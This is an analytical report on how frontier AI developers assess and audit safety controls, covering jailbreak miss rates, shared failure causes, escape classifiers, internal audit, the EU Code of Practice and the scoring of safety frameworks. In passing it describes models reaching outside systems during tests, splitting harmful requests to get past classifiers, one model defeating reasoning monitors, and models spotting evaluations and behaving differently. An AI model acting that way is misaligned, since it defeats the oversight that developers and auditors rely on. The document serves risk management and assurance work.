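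A single control can also have several functions. After Claude models reached outside systems during misconfigured tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data before any of these steps. The Forum warns that much of this knowledge has legitimate uses, and that a model may piece together what the filter removed. Developers also have to avoid counting this control twice in the register. If they test the model after filtering its data, the test scores and the inherent risk estimate based on them already reflect the filter.

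### Key control indicators and if-then pairs

Campos and colleagues suggest measuring how well a control works by a model's score on a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) or by the number of jailbroken interactions per month after release. The monthly count is harder to interpret because a company can count only the jailbreaks it notices. A fall could mean that the safeguards have improved or that the monitoring has got worse.

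Where no continuous measure exists for weight theft, Campos and colleagues would use security levels from the research organisation RAND, which describe the kinds of thief a company's defences should withstand. They would accept a claimed level only if outsiders had audited it.

The mapping in their register consists of if-then pairs, each linking a value of a risk indicator to the control result it requires. Their illustration, which they label fictional, uses Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The paper has "below $500M", but presumably means at least that much.)

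The risk tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the controls are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. In the worked entry, the inherent risk is 8% a year and the tolerance is 0.1%, so the controls may let through at most 1.25% of the risk. If the next model doubled the inherent risk to 16%, the limit would fall to about 0.63%. A developer that couldn't meet it would have to restrict the model's abilities or, as Campos and colleagues propose, pause development until its controls were good enough. They expect developers to adjust ability in practice, because few controls exist for the worst risks.

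The Cybench example also shows how a pair can be incomplete. Security level 3 makes the weights harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a customer from misusing the model through an ordinary account. A model with that score would need a second condition, perhaps a maximum jailbreak rate. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet establish such numerical links with much confidence. Even without precise numbers, the pairs commit a company to controls before it faces the pressure of a launch.

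### Calculating what gets through

Residual likelihood is the inherent likelihood multiplied by the share that the controls let through. If the controls fail independently, that share is the product of their miss rates. Three such controls that each miss 10% of attackers would together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that an attacker who has beaten one control is no more likely than any other attacker to beat the next. Suppose each control still misses 10% of attackers, but half of those failures share one cause, such as a technique known to 5% of attackers that defeats all three controls. Those attackers all get through. The other 95% face three controls that each miss about 5.3% of them, which lets through only about 0.01% of all attackers. In total, about 5% of attackers get through, some 50 times as many as under independence.

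The result is very sensitive to the shared portion:

| Share of each control's failures that have a common cause | Attackers who get past all three controls |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

Testing each control separately would give a 10% miss rate in every row of this table, so a company has to test the controls together to learn which row applies to it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends both kinds of test, since separate tests locate a fault more precisely and combined tests can expose weaknesses in controls that work correctly alone.

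The calculation also affects which control to add next. If half of the failures share a cause, a fourth control with the same weakness leaves the overall miss rate at about 5%, while one that misses 10% of attackers for unrelated reasons reduces it to 0.5%.

Assessors should measure miss rates per attacker rather than per request, because attackers can try again. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, someone who made 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Suspending an account after a few blocked requests may therefore reduce the risk more than a slightly better classifier would.

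### Which AI controls share causes

A single technique can defeat both trained refusals and misuse classifiers, so they are not fully independent layers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that models may comply with a harmful request if someone breaks it into steps, and that classifiers made by prompting a language model have the same weakness. Monitoring that examines one conversation at a time would probably miss such an attack too. The model and classifier are likely to share more weaknesses if the classifier is another copy of the model, an option the Forum describes, because both copies may well misread the same disguised request.

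Controls can also share gaps in a written policy. If a developer trains its model's refusals and its classifiers on the same list of forbidden topics, a dangerous topic missing from the list gets past both. Customer checks and account suspensions depend on identity, so an attacker with many convincing false identities weakens both.

Weight theft is the most damaging shared cause of safeguard failure, because it raises the miss rate of every safeguard around the model to 100%. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that someone who tampers with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

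Control failures in different models can also share a cause. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon builds on the same safety and security layers as its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Reusing them lets Google carry over what it learned from Argon, but a flaw in those layers could expose both models at once. Two register entries, each with an assumed 1% failure rate, may therefore describe the same failure.

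Controls are more independent when they use different information. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity rather than its words, may detect a harmful request that looks innocent. Human reviewers may be better at ambiguous cases, though they are slow and usually see only what an automated system has flagged. Fixing the target's software works even against an attacker with stolen model weights.

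### Design, operation and plans

A control has design effectiveness if it would reduce the risk when working as described. It has operating effectiveness if it works in practice, over time. The café's thermostat was well designed but gave no protection once it broke.

For a misuse classifier, a test on a well-chosen set of dangerous requests is mostly evidence about its design. Evidence about its operation would include logs showing that it ran on all the traffic it was supposed to cover. A well-designed classifier may still miss much of that traffic because it isn't running. For example, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon classifiers, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Even a thorough jailbreak test would not have revealed that the classifiers were off for those exchanges.

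Operating effectiveness also declines, because attackers find new techniques and developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model. The Forum notes that Anthropic's report on its safeguards for Claude 4 included operating requirements that must continue to be met for the safeguards to remain effective. The control's entry in a register could list these requirements, so that a breach of any of them would prompt a review of the residual rating.

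A planned control has neither kind of effectiveness yet. Campos and colleagues record the action plan separately from the status of existing mitigations, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of why this helps. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to find as much as all the participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws) could find together. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success, and it marked the goal complete in October. Until then, a register should not have counted the project as reducing the risk. Even now, the method only finds weaknesses in the classifiers, and the risk falls only when Anthropic fixes them.

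### Google's route from inherent risk to acceptance

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets out the whole sequence in five stages, starting with risk identification. Version 3.1, dated April 2026, was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

**Inherent risk.** Google tests a new frontier model against Google's capability levels before the first external release. Critical levels cover severe harm, and the new "tracked" levels cover significant but not severe harm. Each critical level has a lower alert threshold, and a model that crosses the threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If the model reaches no level, Google treats its risk as acceptable. "Inherent risk" here means what the model can do, rather than an annual probability like the 8% in the worked entry.

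To mitigate risks, Google applies security measures to protect the model weights and deployment measures to prevent misuse. For dangerous cyber ability it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's level 2. It acknowledges that state hackers might want such a model, but judges that stronger security would hold back innovation too much, partly because automated defences could reduce the harm from a theft. In effect, Google accepts some risk of theft by states, which a reader who looked only at the final approval would miss.

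**Residual risk.** Google then assesses how well the deployment measures work, using tests and threat modeling. It can consider how likely someone is to circumvent or disable the measures, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies' models already offer. At a critical level, it also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

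Before external release, an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse risks, Google does not require this judgement about deployment measures for internal use or further development, because it considers its existing background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders.

The sequence sensibly prevents a company from treating the existence of safeguards as proof that they are adequate. Its main weakness is that Google sets no numerical tolerance, so "acceptable" means whatever the governance body accepts. Comparison with competitors loosens the standard further. If another public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards, Google can count its own release as adding less risk. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what protects similar models elsewhere. Google's residual rating could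 therefore fall without any improvement in its own controls. A register should separate reductions due to the company's own controls from those due to a competitor's weak safeguards, since the competitor may later fix them.

### What is known about effectiveness

Public evidence on individual controls is growing, but little of it can be used directly in the calculation. The Frontier Model Forum's report gives no failure rates, but it cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which testers attacked for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many harmful requests). This is encouraging evidence against one important shared cause of failure. It doesn't rule out narrower jailbreaks, and an attacker with a single goal may need only one.

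Refusals also do well in developers' own tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat mode, even under attack. But the jailbreak templates xAI used to test the underlying model each consist of a single message. An attacker who keeps a conversation going for hours and adjusts to each refusal could succeed much more often.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the coverage of its misuse safeguards separately from their robustness to deliberate attack. This is useful because a filter might recognise every plainly worded request and still miss disguised ones. But the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that there was often no way to tell what the report's scores meant. Thezvi also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when motivated to, though this makes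 it worse at hard tasks. A control that a model can evade, even with worse performance, deserves partial credit at most.

Anthropic's August report describes the effectiveness of controls in words rather than numbers. It concludes that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated", and that harm from one other kind is only "somewhat likely" to be. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60% would expect eight times as much harm to get through as one who takes it to mean 95%.

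Evidence from actual use has a different gap, which is that it can't show how often a control fails. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked several scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons, and had banned their accounts. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, the researchers had hidden the purpose of their work to get around the safeguards. These cases show that Anthropic's detection works at least sometimes against people trying to avoid it, but nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

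Test conditions bias these results in both directions. Many developers give testers more access than they expect attackers to have, which tends to make the controls look weaker than they are. But the International AI Safety Report (2026) warns that some models can distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behaviour. Good results for controls against a misaligned model may therefore be partly due to the model detecting the test.

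Some developers and outside researchers have begun to combine such evidence into estimates of residual risk. The Forum describes models that compare risk with and without safeguards, using test data and expert estimates of how many attackers exist and how persistent they are. A sensitivity analysis then shows which assumptions change the estimate most. Given the arithmetic above, the overlap between controls should be among the first assumptions to vary.

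### Adding controls to the worked entry

The imaginary developer can now add its controls. All the miss rates are invented, and each refers to attackers skilled enough to cause a catastrophe with the model's help. The people who check the controls decide how many tests it takes to support a figure like 10%.

| Control | Attackers it misses | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| Customer checks | 25% | Working |
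| Trained refusals | 20% | Working |
| Misuse classifiers | 10% | Working on all customer traffic |
| Monitoring and account suspension | 40% | Working |
| Incident response | Not counted | Plan written, never rehearsed |
| Probe on internal activity | Not counted | Planned for January |

If the four working controls failed independently, they would let through 0.2% of attackers. The residual risk would be 8% × 0.2%, or 0.016% a year, which is within the tolerance of 0.1%. But the company's testers find that 8% of skilled attackers can defeat the refusals, the classifiers and the monitoring by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces. Each control's miss rate stays the same, but the share of attackers who get past all four rises to about 2%.

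| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Share let through | 2%, mostly because of split requests |
| Residual likelihood | 0.16% a year; 0.04% to 0.4% across the expert estimates of inherent risk |
| Severity | Unchanged, because the company has not rehearsed its incident response |
| Risk tolerance | 0.1% a year |
| Decision | General release not accepted; advanced cyber functions for vetted security firms only |

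The shared weakness raises the residual risk tenfold, which puts it above the tolerance. A risk matrix would hide this, because if every likelihood band covers a factor of five, as band 4 does, 0.16% falls in band 1 and the score is 5 out of 25, which many organisations would colour green.

The chief product officer has the authority to restrict access, and doing so improves a control that doesn't depend on reading requests. If stricter vetting cuts the miss rate of the customer checks from 25% to 10%, the residual risk falls to about 0.06% a year. The probe might allow a wider release later. If it stops half of the attackers who get past the other controls, the residual risk under the original customer checks would be 0.08% a year, just within the tolerance. If the company counted the probe now, it could release the model to everyone months before the probe was running.

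## Checking controls from inside the organisation

The imaginary developer's restricted release stays within its risk tolerance only if the stricter customer checks work about as well as the company expects. So far, only the employees who run the checks have said that they do. Those employees know the checks best, but they also want them to work, and their boss, the chief product officer, is responsible for sales. The company needs other employees to test its controls, and at least one of these testers must be able to report a bad result to the board without asking the managers responsible for the controls.

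### The three lines model

Most large companies divide this work using the three lines model. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and run its controls. The second line sets standards, gives expert help and challenges what the first line does. Both are part of management. The third line is internal audit, a team outside management that examines the work of the first two and reports to the board.

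The three lines of defense model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators began to recommend it to banks. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The paper then applies the model to an AI company, where research leads and product managers would be responsible for the risks of their own projects and one executive, such as the chief technology officer, would have final responsibility.

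The second line is mainly the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance staff. Lawyers belong there if they only advise on a launch, but those with the power to decide are part of the first line. Schuett would arguably keep technical safety and ethics teams out of the second line, since they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. That could weaken the second line, because few people elsewhere in the company could tell a good jailbreak test from a bad one.

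Critics have found weaknesses in every part of the model. People in the first line, who take the risks, often earn more by favouring profit over safety. Risk teams may be too close to them or lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show. Extra layers of checking can also make everyone less careful, because people in each layer can assume that another layer will catch the problem.

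There is little evidence on whether the three lines model reduces risk, and Schuett found no high-quality study of the question. The evidence for internal audit is only slightly better. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units did. Audits might produce that result by fixing problems or merely by reassuring people. Readers would therefore learn little about a developer's controls from an announcement that it had adopted the three lines, unless the developer also reported what each line had tested.

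### Why a board would want its own auditors

Non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives this information gap as the main argument for internal audit. The chief risk officer tells the board how high a risk is, and the chief audit executive, who runs internal audit, tells it how far to trust that report. For the worked entry, the chief risk officer might report a residual risk of 0.06% a year, and the chief audit executive might add that this estimate depends on a number nobody has tested.

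Schuett describes four ways in which a developer's model evaluations could mislead its board, and what auditors could do about each:

- The company may never test for a dangerous ability. Auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and find out what other developers test for.
- Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. Auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would show how much weight the tests can bear.
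- The evaluators may be the people who built the model and want to release it. Auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge generous readings.
- A model may behave well only because it is deceiving its testers. Auditors with enough technical skill could run their own experiments on this.

Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. A framework may require a pause if safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate. The final decision would not show whether this incentive influenced them, so Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings and interview staff. He also suggests making internal audit a contact point for whistleblowers, such as an engineer whose manager wants to release a model that shows early signs of seeking power.

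Schuett has three reservations. The first is that audits could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and added weeks or months. He points out that rushing has costs too, as Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Second, he warns that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Third, the quality of an audit depends on the auditors, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI.

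Influence from executives seems the hardest of these problems to solve internally, which is one reason to use outside auditors as well. A company can train its auditors and plan for delays, but a board may not notice that its auditors have become too friendly with management, because it would normally rely on the auditors to report such problems.

### Assurance maps

When several teams check controls, they may test some repeatedly and miss others. Schuett calls for developers to coordinate the work, partly because boards that receive too many separate reports can suffer from "assurance fatigue". One simple tool for this is an assurance map, a table showing who checks each risk and control, how independently and how recently.

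British public bodies have used such tables for years. Treasury guidance encourages departments to map their sources of assurance against the lines of defence so that they can see gaps and duplicated work. NHS organisations keep a board assurance framework, which lists the main risks to the organisation's objectives, the controls on each risk and the evidence that those controls work. It also separates gaps in control from gaps in assurance. The imaginary developer has a gap in control because its probe does not exist yet, and a gap in assurance because nobody has rehearsed its existing incident response plan.

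The developer's map might look like this, with invented results:

| Control | Who checks it | Independence | Last test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter customer checks | The accounts team, which runs them | None | None | "Working"; the team estimates that they miss 10% of skilled attackers |
| Trained refusals | Risk team | Second line | August 2026 | Missed 20 of 100 simulated attackers |
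| Misuse classifiers | Internal audit and outside specialists | Third line | September 2026 | Missed 10 of 100 |
| Monitoring and account suspension | Risk team | Second line | March 2026, on an older model | Missed 40 of 100 |
| Refusals, classifiers and monitoring together | Risk team | Second line | September 2026 | Missed 8 of 100, who split their requests |
| Incident response | Nobody | None | None | Unknown |

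The register marked both the classifiers and the customer checks as "Working". The map shows that people who don't run the classifiers tested them recently, but that the only evidence for the customer checks is their operator's statement that they work.

This gap matters more than the others because the release decision depends on it. About 8% of skilled attackers can get past the refusals, classifiers and monitoring. To keep the residual risk within 0.1% a year, the customer checks can miss at most about 15% of attackers. If the stricter checks are no better than the old ones, which missed 25%, the residual risk is still 0.16% and the company should not have approved even the restricted release.

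The old monitoring test looks worrying too, but it is less urgent. Splitting requests already defeats the monitoring, so its complete failure would hardly change the estimate of residual risk. A board that set priorities only by the dates on the map would probably send its auditors to the wrong control.

### Auditing the model, the systems and the governance

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audits of a frontier developer into three levels. The table applies them to the cyberattack risk.

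| Level | What auditors would examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether evaluations detect dangerous hacking skills, and whether classifiers block harmful answers under attack | Fast | High |
| System | Whether monitoring detects misuse in live traffic, and whether staff can contain an incident | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people weigh the cyber risk before a launch, with the power to stop it | Slowest | Low |

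Assurance about a model becomes outdated faster than assurance about other controls because the model and the attacks on it both keep changing. A refusal test covers one version of a model and the jailbreaks the testers knew about. Further training can alter the refusals, and a new jailbreak can get past them even if the model stays the same. Logging systems and access controls usually change only when engineers decide to change them, and a board's power to stop a launch may stay the same for years. Gomez and colleagues report that major model releases come about every 110 days, so a developer that audited its refusals once a year could release three new models between audits.

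The slower-changing findings take less work to keep up to date, but they are less direct evidence about danger. An audit of monitoring may show that staff would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A governance audit can confirm that the proper committee approved a launch even if the committee had bad information. Before its 2017 breach, the credit reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but still left known software flaws unpatched.

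Gomez and colleagues think that combining the levels gives the most durable assurance, although it costs the most. Combining them also helps because one level's conclusions depend on another's. For example, an auditor who finds that the launch committee relied on a 10% miss rate for customer checks should find out who measured that rate.

### Who does the audits

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to supply the whole team, or keep a chief audit executive and bring in specialists when needed. Gomez and colleagues consider the last arrangement, called co-sourcing, the most flexible.

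In-house auditors learn how the company really works and can see secret material without it leaving the company. But a small company may have to recruit them from its own safety teams, and they could then end up auditing controls they helped to design. A cooling-off period reduces that problem. An outside firm can start sooner and has more experience of running audits, but it may know little about the technology, need access to dangerous information or want to sell the company other services.

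A company can change who does its internal audit over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. An AI developer could reasonably do the same while it trains its own auditors.

Co-sourcing lets a company give outside specialists less access than its internal team has, but this also weakens their conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. The imaginary company's outside specialists would need much less access to secret information to test its classifiers properly, since the test consists of trying to get past them.

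### How often to audit

Auditors have to decide how often to revise their plan and how often to examine each control. Revising the plan takes little work, mostly by the chief audit executive. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. Audits are less frequent. Across industries, companies typically audit high-risk areas annually, moderate-risk ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months.

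Gomez and colleagues propose keeping annual audits for governance and stable systems, and adding faster methods where risks change quickly. A developer could audit a control every quarter for a while after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. It could also order a rapid six-to-eight-week review of a new problem, though this gives weaker assurance. For some systems, software can check the controls continuously.

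Continuous checks are especially useful for finding controls that have stopped running. Software that compared the total number of exchanges with the number Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had processed could probably have found the gap quickly, as long as it counted the contractors' traffic. Someone would have to check that it did, so automated auditing does not remove the need for auditors.

More frequent audits also take up more of the audited staff's time. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allows 100 days for an audit of cyber evaluations. If these are working days, a single auditor would need 20 weeks, or 140 calendar days, which is longer than the 110 days between major releases. Four auditors could finish in five weeks, but the safety staff would have to answer questions from all four while preparing a launch.

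The sample plan also sets aside 80 days for incident response because it is an "untested capability". The imaginary developer should do the same, but only after testing the customer checks that its release decision depends on.

### What auditors can see and how sure they can be

In principle, internal auditors can see everything they need. A frontier developer has good reasons to be careful about this, because an auditor with a copy of the model weights is one more person who could leak them. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four types:

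| Type | Examples | What auditors can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is supposed to decide what |
| Procedural | Written procedures, evaluation methods, system documentation | Whether a control has a sound design |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedure in practice |
| Technical | Logs, test results, model weights | Whether an automated control actually works |

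The same paper gives an example of an audit finding that shows why auditors need to check more than written procedures. Investigators could not properly analyse an incident because the company had deleted important conversation data under its standard retention rules. Auditors who read only those rules could have confirmed that everyone had followed them, but would have needed the incident records to discover that the rules had hindered the investigation.

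The amount of evidence determines the kind of conclusion an auditor can give. Reasonable assurance means the auditor has enough good evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. Limited assurance rests on less work or less access, and auditors usually word it negatively, such as by reporting that they found no sign of a serious problem. An auditor who had read the procedures for the customer checks and interviewed the staff could give limited assurance about how well the checks worked, but reasonable assurance would require attempts to get past them.

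These conclusions can look alike in a summary for the board. A map with a column for the level of assurance would stop directors from treating "we found no problems" as "we looked hard and the control works".

A company can often provide more access without handing over its secrets. It can let auditors work in a clean room, a closed environment from which they can't copy files, or limit how long they have access and how many queries they can run. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, limited access of this kind to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. METR assessed OpenAI's method for testing whether people could retrain an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to make it dangerous. METR didn't test the model itself, so it could reach a conclusion about the method but not about whether the test results were right.

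### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a control fails in a fraction *p* of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. The number of tests grows quickly with the strength of the claim:

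| Claimed effectiveness | Highest failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 10% | About 30 |
| 99% | 1% | About 300 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

A control that is exactly 99.9% effective has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. To have an even chance, a control must fail no more than about once in 4,300 attempts. If the testers find a single failure, they need about 4,700 tests in total to claim with 95% confidence that the control is at least 99.9% effective. They should count every failure, because a company that fixes each one and restarts the count until it gets a clean run will overstate how effective the control is.

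The tests must be independent of one another and resemble real use. A company that rewrites 30 basic prompts in 100 ways has 3,000 prompts, but if the variants of each prompt nearly all pass or fail together, it has learned little more than it would from 30 tests. It would also learn little about longer attacks from single-message prompts, like xAI's jailbreak templates.

For the cyberattack risk, the company has to count attackers rather than prompts in its tests. To show directly that the controls let through no more than the permitted 1.25%, it would need about 240 skilled testers to attack the whole chain without a single success. It probably could not find that many. If it used 30 testers and all of them failed, it could conclude only that the controls let through less than 10%. The residual risk could then be as high as 0.8% a year, eight times the tolerance.

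Testing one control separately can be much cheaper. The company could submit applications from 100 fictitious security firms to its customer checks. If ten get through, the best estimate of the failure rate is 10%, as the accounts team claimed, but the 95% upper bound is about 16%, just above the 15% that the company can accept. The company would then need a larger test or better checks. Fictitious applications are much easier to create than skilled hackers are to find, so the company has little reason to leave this control untested.

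### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

Commitment 8 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns much of this into duties for companies that sign it. Signatories must define who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and giving assurance about systemic risks. The Code also describes an arrangement that counts as fulfilling this duty:

| Responsibility | Who would hold it | In the imaginary company |
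|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership of the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run activities that create the risks, such as research or product development | The chief product officer |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run those activities | The chief risk officer |
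| Assurance to the board that the process is adequate | A suitable person or committee, such as a chief audit executive, supported by internal audit or an equivalent | The chief audit executive |

This is close to the three lines model with the board above it. The Code also supports choosing the chief product officer as risk owner, since it gives ownership to executives whose work creates the risk. That person's sales targets still conflict with owning the risk, and the separate monitoring and assurance roles are meant to counter that conflict.

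A signatory can allocate the work differently if that suits its structure, and the Code mentions internal auditors only "if available". Small and medium-sized companies can follow a simpler arrangement, in which the board itself periodically assesses how the company manages risk.

Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a risk team that has to ask the product team for it may struggle to run 3,000 tests before a launch. The Code also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign it suggests is that employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

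The commitment does not set a minimum amount of testing. A company could fill all four roles without anyone trying to get past its customer checks, although the person responsible for assurance would then find it harder to explain why nobody had tried.

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026. It must still obey the EU AI Act but can show compliance in other ways. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, including by requesting information or access to a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

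### What developers say about responsibility

OpenAI is clearest about oversight. Material changes to its governance framework go to the board of its Irish subsidiary and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that this committee can reverse a decision or require a different course.

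The other roles are harder to match with Commitment 8. The framework does not identify individual risk owners. It mentions legal and compliance reviews of whether risk management functions follow the framework, and a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations on whether risks are acceptable. It also provides for a yearly assessment of the framework, with a plan to fix any failure to follow the Code. These activities could cover much of the monitoring role, but the framework does not identify a chief risk officer, an internal audit function, or anyone who gives the board independent assurance about the whole process.

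OpenAI gives more detail on how it checks its security. It uses internal and external assessments, including attempts to break in, and has outside auditors examine its security controls over a period of time. A board would learn much more from a similar commitment for misuse controls than from a yearly review of the framework.

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, revised in February 2026, as its internal guidebook on catastrophic risks. It presents its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as its answer to California's SB 53. Anthropic cites certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as an independent check on its risk frameworks. Such a certificate is evidence about the management system as a whole, but much weaker evidence that a particular classifier works.

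Anthropic also has a team whose job is to demonstrate how the company's own alignment strategies could fail, and Schuett cites this team as a possible model for auditors. Its work may be more useful than many conventional audits because it looks for failures directly. But the team would count as internal audit in the three lines model only if it were independent of management and reported to the board.

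The Future of Life Institute listed several internal councils at Google DeepMind that could approve plans for responding to dangerous abilities. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, would also periodically review how staff carried out the plans. That description comes from version 2.0 of the company's framework, but version 3.1 also relies on an internal governance body for approval. A body that approves a plan is poorly placed to give independent assurance about it later, because finding a serious flaw would mean admitting that it should not have approved the plan.

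As of late 2025, a leadership team at Meta would decide whether to approve a model, ask for more testing or stop the release. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear who would be on that team. If the team's members also ran product development, the same people could own the risk, judge the evidence and decide on the release.

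## Checking controls from outside

Internal checks are weak when people judge their own work. Outsiders can help, but what they find depends on what the company lets them see. At the imaginary developer, their most useful finding would be that nobody has tested the customer checks that the restricted release depends on. Someone who read only the company's published documents would probably miss this, and the experts it invites to attack its models might miss it too.

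### Scoring published frameworks

Reading a company's safety framework is the easiest outside check, because anyone can do it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from the risk management system that Campos and colleagues proposed, and divided them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it and 100% if the framework meets the highest possible standard. A commitment that uses "we may" scores lower than one that uses "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The study gives reasons for all 780 scores, so companies can challenge the reasoning behind any score they disagree with.

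Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best provision anyone had written for each criterion would score 54%. (The paper's summary has 51%, apparently because it uses OpenAI's own score for risk analysis instead of the combined best.)

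Governance has the widest gap between current practice and the best existing provisions. The median company scores 20%, while a company that copied the best provisions would score 75%. In risk analysis the figures are 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while researchers are still developing ways to analyse AI risks. If so, companies have less excuse for low scores in governance than in risk analysis.

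The scores for individual criteria are more informative than the totals:

| What the framework should contain | Best score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Clear owners for risks | Microsoft, 75% | NVIDIA and Anthropic 50%; the other nine 25% or less |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight score 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven score 0%, including OpenAI and Meta |
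| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| A described standard for protecting weights | G42, 90% | Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, OpenAI 10% |
| A described standard for misuse safeguards | OpenAI, 75% | Anthropic 50%, Meta 10% |
| A measurable standard for misuse safeguards | Nobody above 10% | |

The last row shows the most serious gap. No framework sets a target such as "fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed". The imaginary developer has such a target, because it knows its customer checks must miss no more than about 15% of skilled attackers. Without this limit, an outsider who learned that 20% were getting through couldn't tell whether the company considered that a failure.

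The low totals need careful interpretation. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious benchmark, based partly on nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, who helped create the benchmark, also co-wrote the study. The study discloses that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is for a policy dated May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

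More basically, the study records whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for having a danger threshold even if the threshold were so high that the company would notice a dangerous model too late. A company could also break the commitments in its framework. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card.

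### Grades from an expert panel

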